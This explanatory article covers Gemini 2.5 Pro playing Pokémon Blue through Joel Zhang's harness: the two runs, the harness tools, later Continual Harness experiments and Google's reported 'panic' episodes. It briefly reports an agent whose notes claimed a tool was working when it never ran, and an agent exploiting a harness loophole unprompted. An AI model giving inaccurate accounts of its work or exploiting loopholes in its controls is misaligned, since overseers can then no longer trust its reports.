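# Gemini Plays Pokémon and the reported "panic" of Gemini 2.5 Pro

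## The game, the stream and the two completed runs

Gemini Plays Pokémon is a Twitch livestream in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large language model from Google, plays the Game Boy game *Pokémon Blue*. Joel Zhang, a software engineer with no ties to Google, started it in March 2025, and by mid-June the model had finished the game twice. Google's technical report on the model family, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), gives the fullest account of the two runs. It also briefly describes episodes of simulated "panic", in which the model's reasoning seemed to get worse.

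### How the game works

Game Freak, a Japanese studio, released the first Pokémon games in 1996. The player travels through a fictional region called Kanto, catching creatures called Pokémon and using them to fight wild Pokémon and those of rival trainers. A party holds up to six Pokémon. To win, the player has to earn badges by beating eight Gym Leaders, then defeat four strong trainers called the Elite Four and the reigning Champion, one after another. A player who loses any of these final battles has to start again from the first of the Elite Four. Beating the Champion puts the party in the Hall of Fame, which is what "finishing the game" means here.

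Battles are turn-based. A Pokémon knows up to four moves, and its power points limit how many times it can use each one. Its health is the damage it can still take before it faints. Pokémon Centers, found in most towns, restore the whole party's health and power points for free, and items from shops can do some of this elsewhere. If every Pokémon in the party faints, the player "blacks out", returning to a Pokémon Center and losing half their money. The player also loses time but keeps all badges, items and experience, and the game continues.

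The dungeons between the towns are caves or large buildings, often with several floors. Wild Pokémon attack every few steps in many of them, and there is no Center inside, so a long visit wears the party down. A player can get out at once with DIG, a move that some Pokémon can learn, or with an item called the ESCAPE ROPE, but loses whatever ground they have gained.

Other obstacles call for preparation hours in advance. Small trees block some roads until a Pokémon in the party knows CUT, and crossing water and moving boulders require SURF and STRENGTH. Another move, FLASH, lights up dark caves. To use it in the first run, according to Google, Gemini had to catch ten kinds of Pokémon, walk back to find the character who gives FLASH to players who have done so, catch a Pikachu in a forest near the start of the game, swap it into the party at a computer terminal and teach it the move. A patient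 child can do all this, but it requires keeping track of a goal through many small decisions. The game waits for the player's next input almost everywhere, so a slow player can still win.

### Agents and harnesses

A language model takes in text or images and writes text, so it can't press a button on its own. An agent is a language model run in a loop, in which it receives the state of a task, chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. In *Google I/O 2025*, Pichai (2025) gave Google's definition of agents as systems that combine a model's intelligence with access to tools, so that they can act for a user and under the user's control.

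The harness, which some writers call a scaffold, is the software that gives the model information, memory and tools and carries out the actions it chooses. Zhang described his harness on the stream's About page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025). It ran the game in an emulator, took a screenshot, drew a grid over it, read facts such as the player's position from the game's memory and sent all of this to Gemini. It then turned the model's answer into button presses, waited for the game to change and began again. Each decision by the model counts as one action, even if it contains several button presses. Other Pokémon projects count actions differently, so totals from different streams can't be compared directly.

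### The first run

In February 2025, Google's rival Anthropic launched a stream named Claude Plays Pokémon to show off the abilities of its Claude models as agents. TechRadar's *Google's Gemini AI Is now a Pokémon Master* reports that this stream inspired Zhang. Claude was playing *Pokémon Red*, which is nearly identical to *Blue*. Zhang chose *Blue* for variety and because it was the first Pokémon game he had played. He thought Claude's harness had many shortcomings and wanted to find out how far Gemini could get with better tools. He asked viewers not to treat the result as a benchmark, since the two models had different tools and received different information.

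Run 1 began on 28 March 2025 with Gemini 2.5 Pro Exp 03-25. Zhang was still building the harness, and he changed it in front of the audience when the model ran into trouble. Gemini entered the Hall of Fame on 2 May, after 813 hours of play, or just under thirty-four days.

According to Benzinga, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, joked on 19 April that the company was working on "Artificial Pokémon Intelligence", in reply to a progress report from Logan Kilpatrick, who led Google AI Studio. BusinessGhana's *Gemini has beaten Pokémon Blue* quoted Pichai's post on the night of the victory ("What a finish!"), and PhoneArena reported that he repeated the joke on stage at Google's I/O conference in May. The technical report followed in June. *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* (2025), a blog post of 17 June, quotes from it, and Google put the report on the preprint server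 arXiv in July.

### The second run

Zhang changed the harness during Run 1, so that win did not show that the finished harness could beat the whole game. A fix for a late dungeon, for example, might have broken something that had worked in an early one. Run 2 tested whether the finished harness could win from the start. Zhang promised to intervene only if a limitation of the system itself left Gemini completely stuck, in which case he would fix the problem and start over.

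He launched it on 17 May with a newer version of the model, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 05-06. Five days later Claude Plays Pokémon relaunched with Claude 4, and Zhang restarted too, by popular request, so that viewers could watch both streams side by side. Google counts run 2 from this restart on 22 May. Zhang's own description of the restart is slightly inconsistent. *Gemini Plays Pokemon* mentions "minor harness improvements" but later reports no changes to prompts or tooling. The harness stayed fixed after the restart, and Gemini finished in 406.5 hours, almost exactly half the time of run 1.

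An observer on LessWrong, a discussion forum, recorded the number of actions as well: about 106,500 in run 1 and 36,801 in run 2.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 28 March 2025 | 22 May 2025 (first attempt 17 May) |
| Model version | Exp 03-25 | Preview 05-06 |
| Harness | changed during the run | fixed |
| Hours | 813 | 406.5 |
| Actions | about 106,500 | 36,801 |
| Seconds per action | about 27 | about 40 |
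| Attempts at the Safari Zone | 17 | 5 |
| Seafoam Islands (optional) | avoided | completed |

Run 2 used about 65% fewer actions than run 1 but still took about half as many hours, because each action took about 1.45 times as long, roughly 40 seconds on average instead of 27. The totals are not enough to explain why each action took longer. The newer version may have written more reasoning before each move, Google's servers may have been slower, or the model may have called its tools more often. Fewer actions also don't necessarily mean better decisions throughout, since a model that combines more button presses into one action will also need fewer actions.

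The count for run 1 may be too low. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, a LessWrong post written during that run, reports in a footnote that the stream's timer and action counter were not active for roughly the first 48 hours. Zhang later corrected the timer but not the action counter, because he did not know exactly how many actions were missing. If the final figure still had that gap, the 106,500 actions cover only about 765 hours, and two more days at the same pace would add about 6,700. Run 1 would then total about 113,000 actions and the drop would be 67%, which is only a small change.

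Gemini did better in the Safari Zone in run 2, needing 5 attempts compared with 17 in run 1. The Safari Zone is a park that charges 500 in the game's currency per visit and limits each visit to 500 steps. The player must cross four maps there to get both SURF and STRENGTH. Someone who runs out of steps has to leave and pay again, and someone who fails too often can run out of money and be unable to continue. Not all of Gemini's failures came from poor route-finding. On one visit in run 1, according to the same LessWrong post, the model couldn't accept the item it had come for because its bag was full.

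At the end of run 2, Gemini took seven tries to beat the Elite Four and the Champion. The observer who counted the actions thought this was partly because its party was less overtrained than in run 1. After some of the defeats, the model spent many hours going back through Victory Road, the dungeon before the Elite Four, although it could have used the move FLY to go straight there. On one try, Gemini lost when the Champion had only one Pokémon left, without having used the items that would have revived its only strong fighter. Avoidable mistakes like these took up a good part of the run's 406.5 hours.

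### Why the second run was faster

Zhang changed the harness and the prompt as well as the model, so the two runs cannot show how much of the saving came from the newer model.

Google also ran the smaller, faster Gemini 2.5 Flash in the same harness as 2.5 Pro and found that the choice of model strongly affected how far the agent got. But this is weak evidence of how much progress would differ between two versions of Pro released about six weeks apart.

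Run 2 started with the harness tools that were added during run 1. The pathfinder, a second instance of Gemini that plans routes, was added on 14 April, seventeen days into the thirty-five-day first run, so Gemini played nearly half of that run without it. That alone could account for a large share of the hours saved in run 2, though nobody can say how large without replaying those weeks.

The prompt changed for run 2 because Gemini had confused *Pokémon Blue* with its later remakes, *FireRed* and *LeafGreen*. In *Blue*, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In the remakes, he wants a special item named TEA, which does not exist in *Blue*. At several points Gemini lost many hours looking for TEA or trying to hand it over. The new prompt told the model to play as someone completely new to the game and to disregard what it knew about the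 game's events, item locations and where Pokémon appear. This instruction also made the run a somewhat cleaner test of reasoning as opposed to recall.

Google judged that the newcomer prompt at least partly worked, since several confusions with other games did not recur in run 2. It also thought the prompt may have hurt the model in a few critical places by discouraging it from using knowledge that happened to be correct. Overall, the prompt could have either shortened or lengthened the total time.

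Gemini finished run 2 in half the time of run 1, despite taking a harder route to Cinnabar Island, home of the seventh gym. In run 1 it got there by an easy sea route. In run 2 it went through the Seafoam Islands, an optional five-floor dungeon of boulders and currents that Google says is probably the hardest in the game.

Luck also affects how long a run takes. Claude had taken very different amounts of time to get out of Mt. Moon, an early cave, depending on where it happened to wander. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* estimates that a rigorous test would need at least ten full playthroughs, which might take a year, and by then there would be new models to test. Each version of Gemini 2.5 Pro has only one completed run. To begin separating the causes would have taken at least a third run, with the March version in the finished harness.

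## What the harness did and what the model did

Gemini played *Pokémon Blue* through Zhang's harness, not by watching a screen and pressing buttons as a person does. Before every decision, the harness turned much of the game into text. It also kept a record of earlier decisions and gave Gemini helpers for hard problems. How much credit the model deserves for the two wins depends on what the harness left for it to do.

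### One turn, step by step

A turn is one pass through the loop and ends in one action. The harness sends Gemini the screenshot with its grid, which helps the model locate things. It also sends facts, including the condition of the party, from the game's RAM (the working memory that holds the game's state). Google describes these facts as a subset of the RAM, meant to give the model enough information to play.

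The harness then adds a text map. Squares that Gemini has not seen stay hidden, as in strategy games with a "fog of war". Once Gemini explores a square, the harness stores its coordinates, its type (such as ground, water, grass or a tree that CUT can remove) and how many times Gemini has visited it. The harness also labels the doors and stairs that lead to other maps. Viewers could see a picture of this map above the game, but Gemini received only the text version.

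Every request to Gemini included a system prompt, with standing instructions to play *Pokémon Blue*, try to beat it and explore. The prompt also included an explanation of how to read the map and what Google calls a small number of general tips. Some tips were fairly specific, such as a reminder, recalled by one LessWrong commenter, to use SURF when a long route crosses water.

Gemini reasons about all this in writing, then either chooses its next button presses or hands the problem to one of two specialised tools. The harness then presses the buttons, with a delay between presses.

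### Memory, goals and helpers

A language model retains nothing between turns except what the harness puts back into its context. Zhang's harness kept a running list of actions and replaced it with a summary every 100 turns, mainly to reduce the amount of text it had to send. Every 1,000 turns, it compressed the existing summaries again. Run 2 lasted 36,801 actions, so at that rate a fact from the first gym had to be preserved through about 35 compressions to still be available at the Elite Four. The harness stored the map separately and exactly, so compression did not affect it.

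Gemini also maintained a primary, a secondary and a tertiary goal, along with notes on contingency plans, preparation, exploration and the make-up of its team. It could change its goals at any time, and Google was impressed that it generally kept them for as long as they were needed.

Every 25 turns, another instance of the model, Guidance Gemini, read the same context, criticised the recent play and tried to point out false beliefs. It also wrote a "walkthrough" suggesting what to do next. According to *Gemini Plays Pokemon*, the walkthrough came entirely from the model's training data and was often wrong or incomplete. Zhang had considered supplying a real walkthrough but decided it would be unfair. A critic with the same training as the player is likely to share its misconceptions, and Google reports that Guidance Gemini was responsible for some of the false ideas the player fixated on.

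For the pathfinder, Gemini was prompted to simulate a path-finding algorithm in its reasoning and then check the route against the map. Zhang gave breadth-first search as an example, which searches every square one step away, then every square two steps away, and so on until it reaches the target. No program ran the search, so the model had to keep track of all the squares in its written reasoning.

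The other tool, the Boulder Puzzle Strategist, was for the boulder puzzles in Victory Road. They resemble Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes crates and can easily get one stuck. The tool's prompt described how boulders move and what form the answer should take, but the model had to work out the solution itself. Zhang added the tool after Gemini had solved two of the four puzzles on its own but was making slow progress on the others.

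Both tools were instances of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Gemini wrote most of their prompts. They let the same model work on a narrower task without having to think about the rest of the game. Gemini also had to recognise when it needed them. The Decoder's *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokémon Blue* took this as a sign that the model could at least tell routine situations from complex ones.

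### How much the harness contributed

The harness gave Gemini 2.5 Pro most of its information about the screen as text. The model scored well on tests with real-world images but struggled to make direct use of the Game Boy's pixels. When Zhang removed all images from its context during one part of the game, it played roughly as well as before. Google concluded that most of the model's performance did not depend significantly on the images. The test covered only that part of the game and measured nothing precisely, but the result is consistent with how much the text already contained, including which areas were water and which were grass.

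People asked Zhang whether changing the harness during run 1 was cheating. He replied that it was not, because the project was still in development and he meant the changes to improve the model's general reasoning and decision-making. He said he had given Gemini no walkthroughs or directions through places such as Mt. Moon, but he admitted one exception. In the Rocket Hideout, a criminal gang's base, the player needs the Lift Key to operate an elevator, and Zhang told Gemini to talk to a gang member twice to get it. He considered the need for a second conversation a bug in the original game that *Pokémon Yellow* later fixed. He added that the developers of Claude Plays Pokémon had made similar refinements before their stream went live.

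This is a reasonable defence against the charge that Zhang was giving Gemini answers. But someone who improves a harness while watching an agent get stuck in a particular game will end up with a harness that suits that game, and Run 2 started with a harness developed this way. The boulder tool, for example, contained no solutions, but it existed because Gemini was struggling in one dungeon.

People also objected to the map. Zhang called this a matter of opinion and argued that human players build a map in their heads, which language models can't yet do by themselves. However, the harness's map was more reliable than most people's memories, since it kept every square it recorded and counted every visit.

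The comparison with Claude Plays Pokémon shows how hard it is to rank models that use different harnesses. According to *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, David Hershey, an Anthropic employee, ran that stream and, like Zhang, experimented with his harness. Claude had an automatic navigation tool that Gemini lacked, while Gemini had its pathfinder. Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed about 35,000 actions to earn three badges, nearly as many as Gemini needed for the whole of run 2. The LessWrong observer who reported these figures attributed most of the difference to Gemini's more advanced harness.

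Another LessWrong post, *Research Notes*, describes an attempt to run Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 on *Pokémon Red* with code based on Hershey's basic harness. Its anonymous author already believed that results depended heavily on the harness, but did not appreciate how much until trying it.

### What the model contributed

Google's runs with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash in the harness showed that progress depended substantially on the model as well as the harness. Both models started with Charmander. Flash took much less time over each action but needed more actions, and it progressed through the game far more slowly. It couldn't plan routes as long as those 2.5 Pro found, and it often failed to find simpler ones. Luck is a poor explanation for repeated failures at the same kind of task, though it could affect how quickly either model got through a particular cave.

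The pathfinder results support the same conclusion. The pathfinder often had to reason over more than 100,000 tokens of context, and it found routes of up to 50 actions, with a few as long as 150. It solved the spinning-floor mazes of the Rocket Hideout in one attempt. These results show that 2.5 Pro could carry out a long calculation in words without losing its place, if it was given an accurate map. They are little evidence about the best way to build a game-playing program, because ordinary route-finding software could find the same routes almost instantly.

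Gemini could also stick to a plan for a long time. In a run that began with Charmander, a Fire-type Pokémon, it lost to Misty, a Gym Leader whose Water-type Pokémon have the advantage over Fire. It then spent more than 24 hours training a Pikachu and a Bellsprout, both strong against Water types, and won the rematch.

Google's most striking example is an escape from a trap that the harness had created. On the Cycling Road, a slope pushes the player south unless something is in the way. Two squares there are open only to the north, and a player who lands on one has to press buttons in quick succession to get out. Zhang's harness put a delay between presses that made this impossible. Gemini landed on one of these squares and spent four hours trying to leave. Walking, the ESCAPE ROPE and DIG all failed. Gemini finally escaped by using FLY, which carries the player to any town they have visited.

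Google argues that Gemini cannot have learned this solution from its training data, because the situation never arises in the normal game. That is probably true of the exact situation, but the training data surely covered what FLY does. Gemini's own contribution was to use FLY, an ordinary means of travel, to escape a trap, and a person familiar with the game might have thought of that in less than four hours.

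### Letting the model build its own tools

A commenter under *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* thought the project mostly tested one programmer's skill at building harnesses, and wanted to see a model build its own. Someone replied that Gemini had written much of the harness code, but only by following instructions.

*Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Zhang replaced his specialised helpers with general tools for writing notes, running code and creating new helpers in later runs, starting with *Pokémon Yellow Legacy*, a fan-made version of *Yellow*. The agent beat the Elite Four on that game's hard mode in August 2025. Without being asked, it found a loophole in the harness and turned it into a tool for entering long sequences of button presses.

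This freedom led to new kinds of failure. On 29 August 2025, the agent tried to fly to the Power Plant, which is not an available flight destination. It wrote a tool to navigate the menu, but the harness would run such a tool only if the model entered "tool" in its list of buttons. The agent entered "Down" instead, so the harness pressed Down and did not run the tool, while the agent's notes recorded that the tool was working. The agent sent the same response 842 times. The episode lasted 1,003 turns, or about three and a half hours, until the menu returned to where it had started and the agent identified that the Power Plant was not on the list. Most of this might have been prevented by a clear error message or by the model checking whether its tool had run.

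In late 2025 Zhang raced Gemini 3 Pro against 2.5 Pro in *Pokémon Crystal*, a sequel set in a new region. He describes the race in *Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal*. Both models used the same harness, so the race compared them more directly than the two runs of *Blue* did. Karten, Zhang and colleagues found that 3 Pro reached comparable early milestones in about half as many turns, with about 60% fewer tokens.

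The gap was widest at the Olivine Lighthouse, a tower with pits in its floors. Gemini 3 Pro at first assumed the pits were dangerous, but after running out of safer ideas it stepped into one, and that was the way forward. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept cycling through bad assumptions and took 16,403 turns to earn the Fog Badge, normally the fourth of the game's sixteen.

Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with "Operation Zombie Phoenix"* reports that 2.5 Pro earned only four badges, while 3 Pro finished the game in 17 days using 1.88 billion tokens. It projects that 2.5 Pro would have needed 69 days and more than 15 billion tokens to finish. That projection is shaky because 2.5 Pro had spent thousands of turns stuck in one place.

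Gemini 3 Pro also made better use of the screen. In the eighth gym, according to Quantum Zeitgeist, it escaped from a loop by noticing in the screenshots that some boulders had already fallen, which the RAM data did not show. It also estimated opponents' health from the screenshots. The result of the test without images therefore applies to 2.5 Pro in *Blue* and may not hold for newer models.

In the forum thread *Gemini 3 Pro vs. 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal*, one commenter pointed out that a single run per model is not strong evidence, and another suspected that 3 Pro had trained on accounts of where 2.5 Pro had struggled. A harness can also hold a model back. As in run 2 of *Blue*, Zhang told the models in his prompt not to rely on what they already knew about the game, and this seems to have had some effect. When he asked the model outside the game about a switch puzzle, it usually gave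 the right solution, but the agent had trouble with the same puzzle during play.

### Separating the harness from the model

Karten, a researcher at Princeton, and his colleagues later automated Zhang's part of the work. During the first run of *Blue*, Zhang had watched the model play, noticed problems and rewritten the harness himself. In Continual Harness, a second instance of the model does this at regular intervals. It reads the recent play for signs of trouble, such as going in circles or failed tool calls, and edits the prompt, helpers, reusable skills and stored memories while the game continues.

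Karten, Zhang and colleagues compared this system with a minimal harness that gave the model a screenshot, a text map of the surrounding squares, buttons to press and a generic prompt. They used three Gemini 3 models and measured progress through the first three gyms of *Pokémon Emerald* and the cost of running the model.

| Gemini 3 model | Minimal harness | Continual Harness |
|---|---|---|
| Pro | 98% of milestones for $215 | 100% for $130 |
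| Flash | 77% for $30 | 80% for $42 |
| Flash-Lite | 20% for $11 | 13% or less, for a similar or higher cost |

The Pro result is for a harness built from scratch. The Flash result is for a version that inherited an earlier run's harness and kept revising it, and Flash's other results varied widely. Continual Harness made the strongest model cheaper to run and the weakest one worse. How much a harness helps therefore depends on whether the model can use it, so it makes little sense to give the model and harness separate shares of credit and add them up.

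*The PokéAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) tested different models in one harness and also tried other harnesses. The task was to reach and defeat the first Gym Leader in *Emerald*. In the paper's own harness, Gemini 3 Flash took about 2 hours 24 minutes on average, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 took about 6 to 21 hours. An average human needed 1 hour 22 minutes. Even leading models lost track of where they were in the game when run in harnesses designed for programming, such as Claude Code. With no harness, they made effectively no progress.

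That last result seems to clash with the 98% that Gemini 3 Pro achieved in the minimal harness. The experiments differed in several ways, but one likely reason for the difference is that even the minimal harness included a text map. This fits with *Blue*, where 2.5 Pro struggled to read the screen but could plan long routes once the harness had turned the screen into text.

Smaller models still depend heavily on such help. In September 2026 Jev, a small model built to make decisions, finished *Pokémon Red* with a route planner and a guide, but reportedly couldn't leave the first town without them. Among larger models, Claude has also completed *Red*. By October 2026 Gemini 4 was playing *Minecraft*, an open-world building game with no set route.

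## The reported panic and the failures around it

Google's technical report describes the panic in only four sentences, under the heading "Agent Panic" in an appendix, after longer passages on false beliefs and difficult mazes. The main discussion of the Pokémon runs covers other weaknesses, such as trouble reading the screen, but not panic.

### The passage on panic

Google reports that various situations in the game caused Gemini to simulate "panic", but it describes only one, in which the party was low on health or power points. The model's written reasoning then repeatedly mentioned the need to heal immediately or get out of the dungeon, for instance with DIG or an ESCAPE ROPE.

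Wanting to heal a weak party is good play, and some of the repetition came from how the agent worked. The harness sent Gemini the party's condition before every action, and Gemini reasoned in writing each time. If health stayed low for fifty turns, even a sensible player might write fifty times that it had to heal. Google presumably saw something beyond this, but does not explain how much repetition it counted as panic. The urgency seems out of proportion to the danger, since a player who blacks out loses only time and half their money.

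Google then reports that this state "appears to correlate" with a visible decline in the model's reasoning. The word "simulate" describes the model's behaviour and leaves open whether it felt anything, and a correlation does not show that the panic caused the mistakes. PC Gamer's headline linked the panic to the 800 hours of the first run, but Google did not make that link.

The one concrete example of worse reasoning is that, during the panic, Gemini completely stopped using the pathfinder, its route-planning helper, for stretches of play. This is the most useful detail in the passage because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of how well Gemini was reasoning. These stretches must have come after 14 April 2025, when Zhang added the pathfinder.

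Describing a stretch without pathfinder calls as "forgetting" is an interpretation, though. Zhang explains in *Gemini Plays Pokemon* that the model could either plot a route by hand or call the pathfinder. Gemini may have considered the tool and decided against it, which would be a different kind of mistake, or no mistake if the way out was short.

The last piece of evidence is that the episodes were common enough for people in the Twitch chat to notice when one was happening. The panic is therefore unlikely to have been a single odd incident, and people outside Google recognised the pattern too. But viewers who have learned to expect panic will tend to see it, and they would have had little reason to comment when Gemini calmly walked a weak party out of a cave.

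### What a measurement would have needed

Google does not say how many episodes there were or provide a transcript of any. It also gives no measure of reasoning quality and no comparison with calm play in similar places. It refers to "the playthrough" without identifying the run, but the two completed runs used different model versions and harnesses. In at least one other run, Gemini started with Charmander instead of Squirtle. If all the episodes came from the first run, the finished harness might already have fixed the problem.

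Part of this would have been fairly easy to measure. The harness read the party's health from the game's memory, and a log of the model's output would include every call to the pathfinder. Someone could group all of Gemini's turns walking through dungeons by the party's health and compare how often it called the pathfinder in each group.

The comparison would have to leave out battles. A weak party in a cave spends many of its turns fighting or using items, when a route planner is no help, so Gemini could call the planner less often per turn even if it navigated exactly as before. The comparison would also have to cover one dungeon at a time, since some need far more route planning than others.

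Without figures like these, the passage supports only the claim that people who watched a lot of the play saw Gemini dwell on healing and escape, and often make poor decisions at the same time. These observations are a good reason to look for an effect, but they don't show how large it was or what caused it.

### A weakened party in a cave

If low health did lead Gemini to neglect the pathfinder, each problem could have made the other worse. This is an inference from how the game works, not a finding Google reports.

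Suppose, with invented numbers, that the party has 40 health left in total and is deep in a cave where a wild Pokémon attacks every ten steps on average. If the party loses 5 health in each battle, it can walk about 80 steps before its last member faints. If the pathfinder finds a 60-step route to the exit, the party fights about six battles and gets out with about 10 health left. If Gemini navigates without the pathfinder and needs 100 steps, the last member faints about 20 steps before the exit. The party's health keeps falling while it wanders, which would prolong the alarm that led Gemini to skip the pathfinder.

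Using DIG or an ESCAPE ROPE ends this loop at once, and blacking out ends it too. Gemini might find a short route without help. Nothing in the loop can end the game, so it would probably just waste hours of play. Those hours could add up if Gemini kept entering the same cave, taking damage, escaping and starting again from the entrance.

### Repeated actions and false beliefs

Gemini also failed in ways not obviously related to danger. The model could accept more than a million tokens of context, but Google observed that once the context grew well past 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. Google calls this observation anecdotal.

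Context length alone probably doesn't explain the repetition, since the pathfinder often worked with more than 100,000 tokens and still found long routes. The pathfinder had a single puzzle to solve, while the playing model's context was full of its own earlier actions. A language model continues the text in its context, so after hundreds of similar actions, it is likely to produce another.

Google distinguishes finding a fact in a long context from using that context to plan. Gemini was good at the first. In a separate test, it had to find a one-second scene in a 46-minute video and report the colour of a T-shirt and the time at which it appeared. It got the colour right in all three trials, and its times were never off by more than three seconds. The test did not measure how well Gemini could plan the next hour of a game from a long record of the previous ones.

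The programmer Simon Willison quoted a Hacker News user who had noticed that Gemini 2.5's output got worse at around the same context length, especially when the context contained many distractions and dead ends. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that the problem was not limited to Pokémon. The user dealt with it by having the model write a summary and giving that to a fresh instance. Zhang's harness did much the same by replacing old actions with summaries.

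The long search for TEA, the item found only in the remakes, started differently, with something Gemini had learned in training. Such a search is hard to end because failing to find an item in one building doesn't show that it isn't in the next. To stop, Gemini had to question the goal itself, and more exploration would not necessarily prompt that.

Google uses the term "context poisoning" for cases where false statements about the game get into the agent's goals and summaries. Once there, they can take a very long time to correct. In one of Google's examples, Gemini treats entering and leaving a house as a possible way to get a guard to move.

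The design of the harness suggests how such an idea could last. Gemini makes it a goal and acts on it. A summary then replaces the original record of those turns. If the summary keeps the idea but omits the signs that it was wrong, Gemini no longer has that evidence. Guidance Gemini, the critic, reads the same context and may repeat the idea in its advice. Even if Gemini later corrects its goal, the error can remain in the summary and the advice.

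Context poisoning could also lead Gemini to black out on purpose instead of trying to walk out. This is a reasonable plan for an agent that wrongly believes it is trapped. The Ukrainian outlet Українська правда reports that Claude also deliberately let its party faint in Mt. Moon, because it expected to reappear at the other end of the cave. The game instead sends the player back to the last Pokémon Center they used.

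Deliberately blacking out fits poorly with the panic that Google describes, because a panicking agent treats low health as an emergency rather than causing it. In both cases, the agent may give up on a dungeon it could have finished.

### Puzzles that need a detour

Gemini had particular trouble with mazes where the player must first move away from a goal that looks close. Google calls these "topological traps" and gives three examples. On the third basement floor of the Rocket Hideout, an item and the correct staircase both lie to the south, but the player can reach them only by going the long way round. The only way through the Route 13 maze is a narrow pass along the top. On the third floor of Victory Road, the player has to push a boulder from the upper right to a switch in the upper left, ignoring other boulders, ladders and exits to the south.

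An agent that chooses a few steps at a time can easily fail here, because each step towards the goal looks like progress. But the pathfinder solved the Rocket Hideout floor in one attempt. Google found that the model could solve such puzzles when it had to plan the whole route at once and the context was not too long.

Neglecting the pathfinder would therefore do the most harm in these mazes. An agent preoccupied with escape would also do badly there, because a nearby exit can draw it the wrong way. Nobody has shown that Gemini's panics were worse in such places, but future tests could usefully record where each episode happens.

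### Evidence from later runs

The paper by Karten and colleagues, of which Zhang is a lead author, covers thousands of hours of play but never mentions panic. It reports that the agent repeatedly acted on assumptions it had not checked, left out parts of its tool calls, and struggled to pursue several goals at once. The paper's automatic system looks for navigation loops, failed tool calls, stalled goals and missed chances to explore, but has no category for alarm or low health. Zhang's earlier page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon*, doesn't mention panic either, though its purpose was to explain the harness and the rules to viewers.

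The paper doesn't mention panic, but this is weak evidence that panic disappeared, because the paper is about improving harnesses and there was no particular reason for it to discuss every odd behaviour from the first game. Its account of the agent's failed attempt to fly to the Power Plant in *Yellow Legacy* is more useful. That attempt kept the agent in one menu for 1,003 turns.

Karten and colleagues found that the agent mostly created new tools during the first 50 to 200 turns of a new difficulty. After more than 500 turns without progress, it stopped creating them and went back to repeating itself. This resembles the reported panic, in which Gemini stopped using the pathfinder, but nothing in the account suggests that the party was in danger, so being stuck for a long time may be enough to cause this kind of failure.

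The same episode shows that a written warning can have little effect. The agent had added a rule to its memory that it must trust its new tool's output. It later reminded itself to watch for untested assumptions and confirmation bias, but then continued in the menu for about 200 more turns. A line in the prompt telling Gemini to stay calm might have been just as ineffective.

The agent's battles in *Yellow Legacy* are a small piece of counterevidence. It needed roughly twenty attempts at the Elite Four and reached the Champion only four times, winning on the fourth. Its battle instructions became more structured over these defeats. Repeated danger did not stop it from improving its methods, although it may still have made poor choices in individual fights when its party was weak.

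### Four possible explanations

The simplest explanation for the reported decline is that low health tends to occur in parts of the game that are already hard. A party weakens after a long time in a large dungeon, far from a Pokémon Center, where routes are complicated and mistakes are common. Gemini might have played just as badly there with a healthy party.

A researcher could test this directly with an emulator by saving the game at one spot, making a copy with the party's health restored, and running the agent many times from each version with the same notes and goals. Karten and colleagues already start agents from saved games in the middle of *Pokémon Red*. If Gemini neglected the pathfinder equally often in both versions, the place would explain the decline, and the talk of healing would be a side effect.

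If the model played worse with the weak party, its repeated sentences about healing and escape could be the cause. Each one stays in the context for a while, and the model may continue the pattern, much as it repeated old actions in long contexts. To check this, the researcher could delete the earlier sentences but leave the current health figures in place. If play then improved, that would suggest the accumulated text was responsible. The logs of the original runs might also provide evidence, since play should get worse as these sentences accumulate and improve just after a summary, unless the summary repeats them.

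Gemini may instead have imitated how people write under stress. Its training data surely included many descriptions of frightened people who repeat themselves and overlook obvious solutions. If its context reads like an emergency, the model might continue in the same manner, mistakes included. The word "simulate" fits this explanation, although Google does not propose the explanation itself. An experiment could distinguish it from simple repetition by giving the agent the same number of reminders to heal in either an alarmed or a neutral style. If only the alarmed reminders made it play worse, the tone would matter, but if both styles did equal harm, human stress would not be needed to explain the result.

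Alternatively, an urgent goal may have displaced the others. *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* gives roughly this interpretation, describing the panic as too narrow a focus on the stressful problem. The agent's later difficulty with several goals at once is also consistent with this. But it accounts less well for how little Gemini used the pathfinder, since the tool is a good way to find the exit from a cave and a strong focus on escape ought to have led to more calls. The explanation works better if Gemini thought of escape only in terms of DIG and the ESCAPE ROPE.

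The Safari Zone provides a rough check on whether urgency alone made Gemini neglect its tools, because its 500-step limit creates urgency without threatening the party's health. Google credits Gemini's tools with solving the Safari Zone route, so urgency did not always keep the model from using them. But that doesn't show how often it neglected them on its failed visits. A better test would give the agent a healthy party and one urgent goal, stated once in neutral language. If it still stopped calling the pathfinder, the urgent goal would be enough to explain the lapse, without low health, a build-up of alarm or a frightened tone.

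## What commentators concluded and what tests under pressure found

In June 2025 several news outlets reported on Google's short passage about panic. Most presented it as a story about an AI that cracks under stress or can't play a children's game. Later experiments, mostly with other models, tested whether pressure or distressed language changes what a model does.

### Stress, slow play and the word "panic"

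NDTV's *Google's AI Chatbot Panics When Playing Video Game Meant For Children* describes chatbots that "sweat bullets" over games young children can master. It adds that models don't feel emotions, but that their actions mimic the poor, hasty decisions people make under stress. Google does not mention haste. Gemini repeated itself and stopped calling its route planner, neither of which requires haste. NDTV also presents panic as the cause of the decline, but Google reported only a correlation.

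TechCrunch's account made a different mistake, at least as Ukrainska Pravda's *Google Gemini "panicked" while playing Pokémon* relayed it. It said that Gemini stops using its tools and reasons worse as a result. Google names only one neglected tool, the pathfinder, and gives the neglect as an example of worse reasoning, not its cause. Forcing the agent to call the pathfinder would fix the problem if the neglect were the cause, but if it is a symptom, the agent might still make other mistakes.

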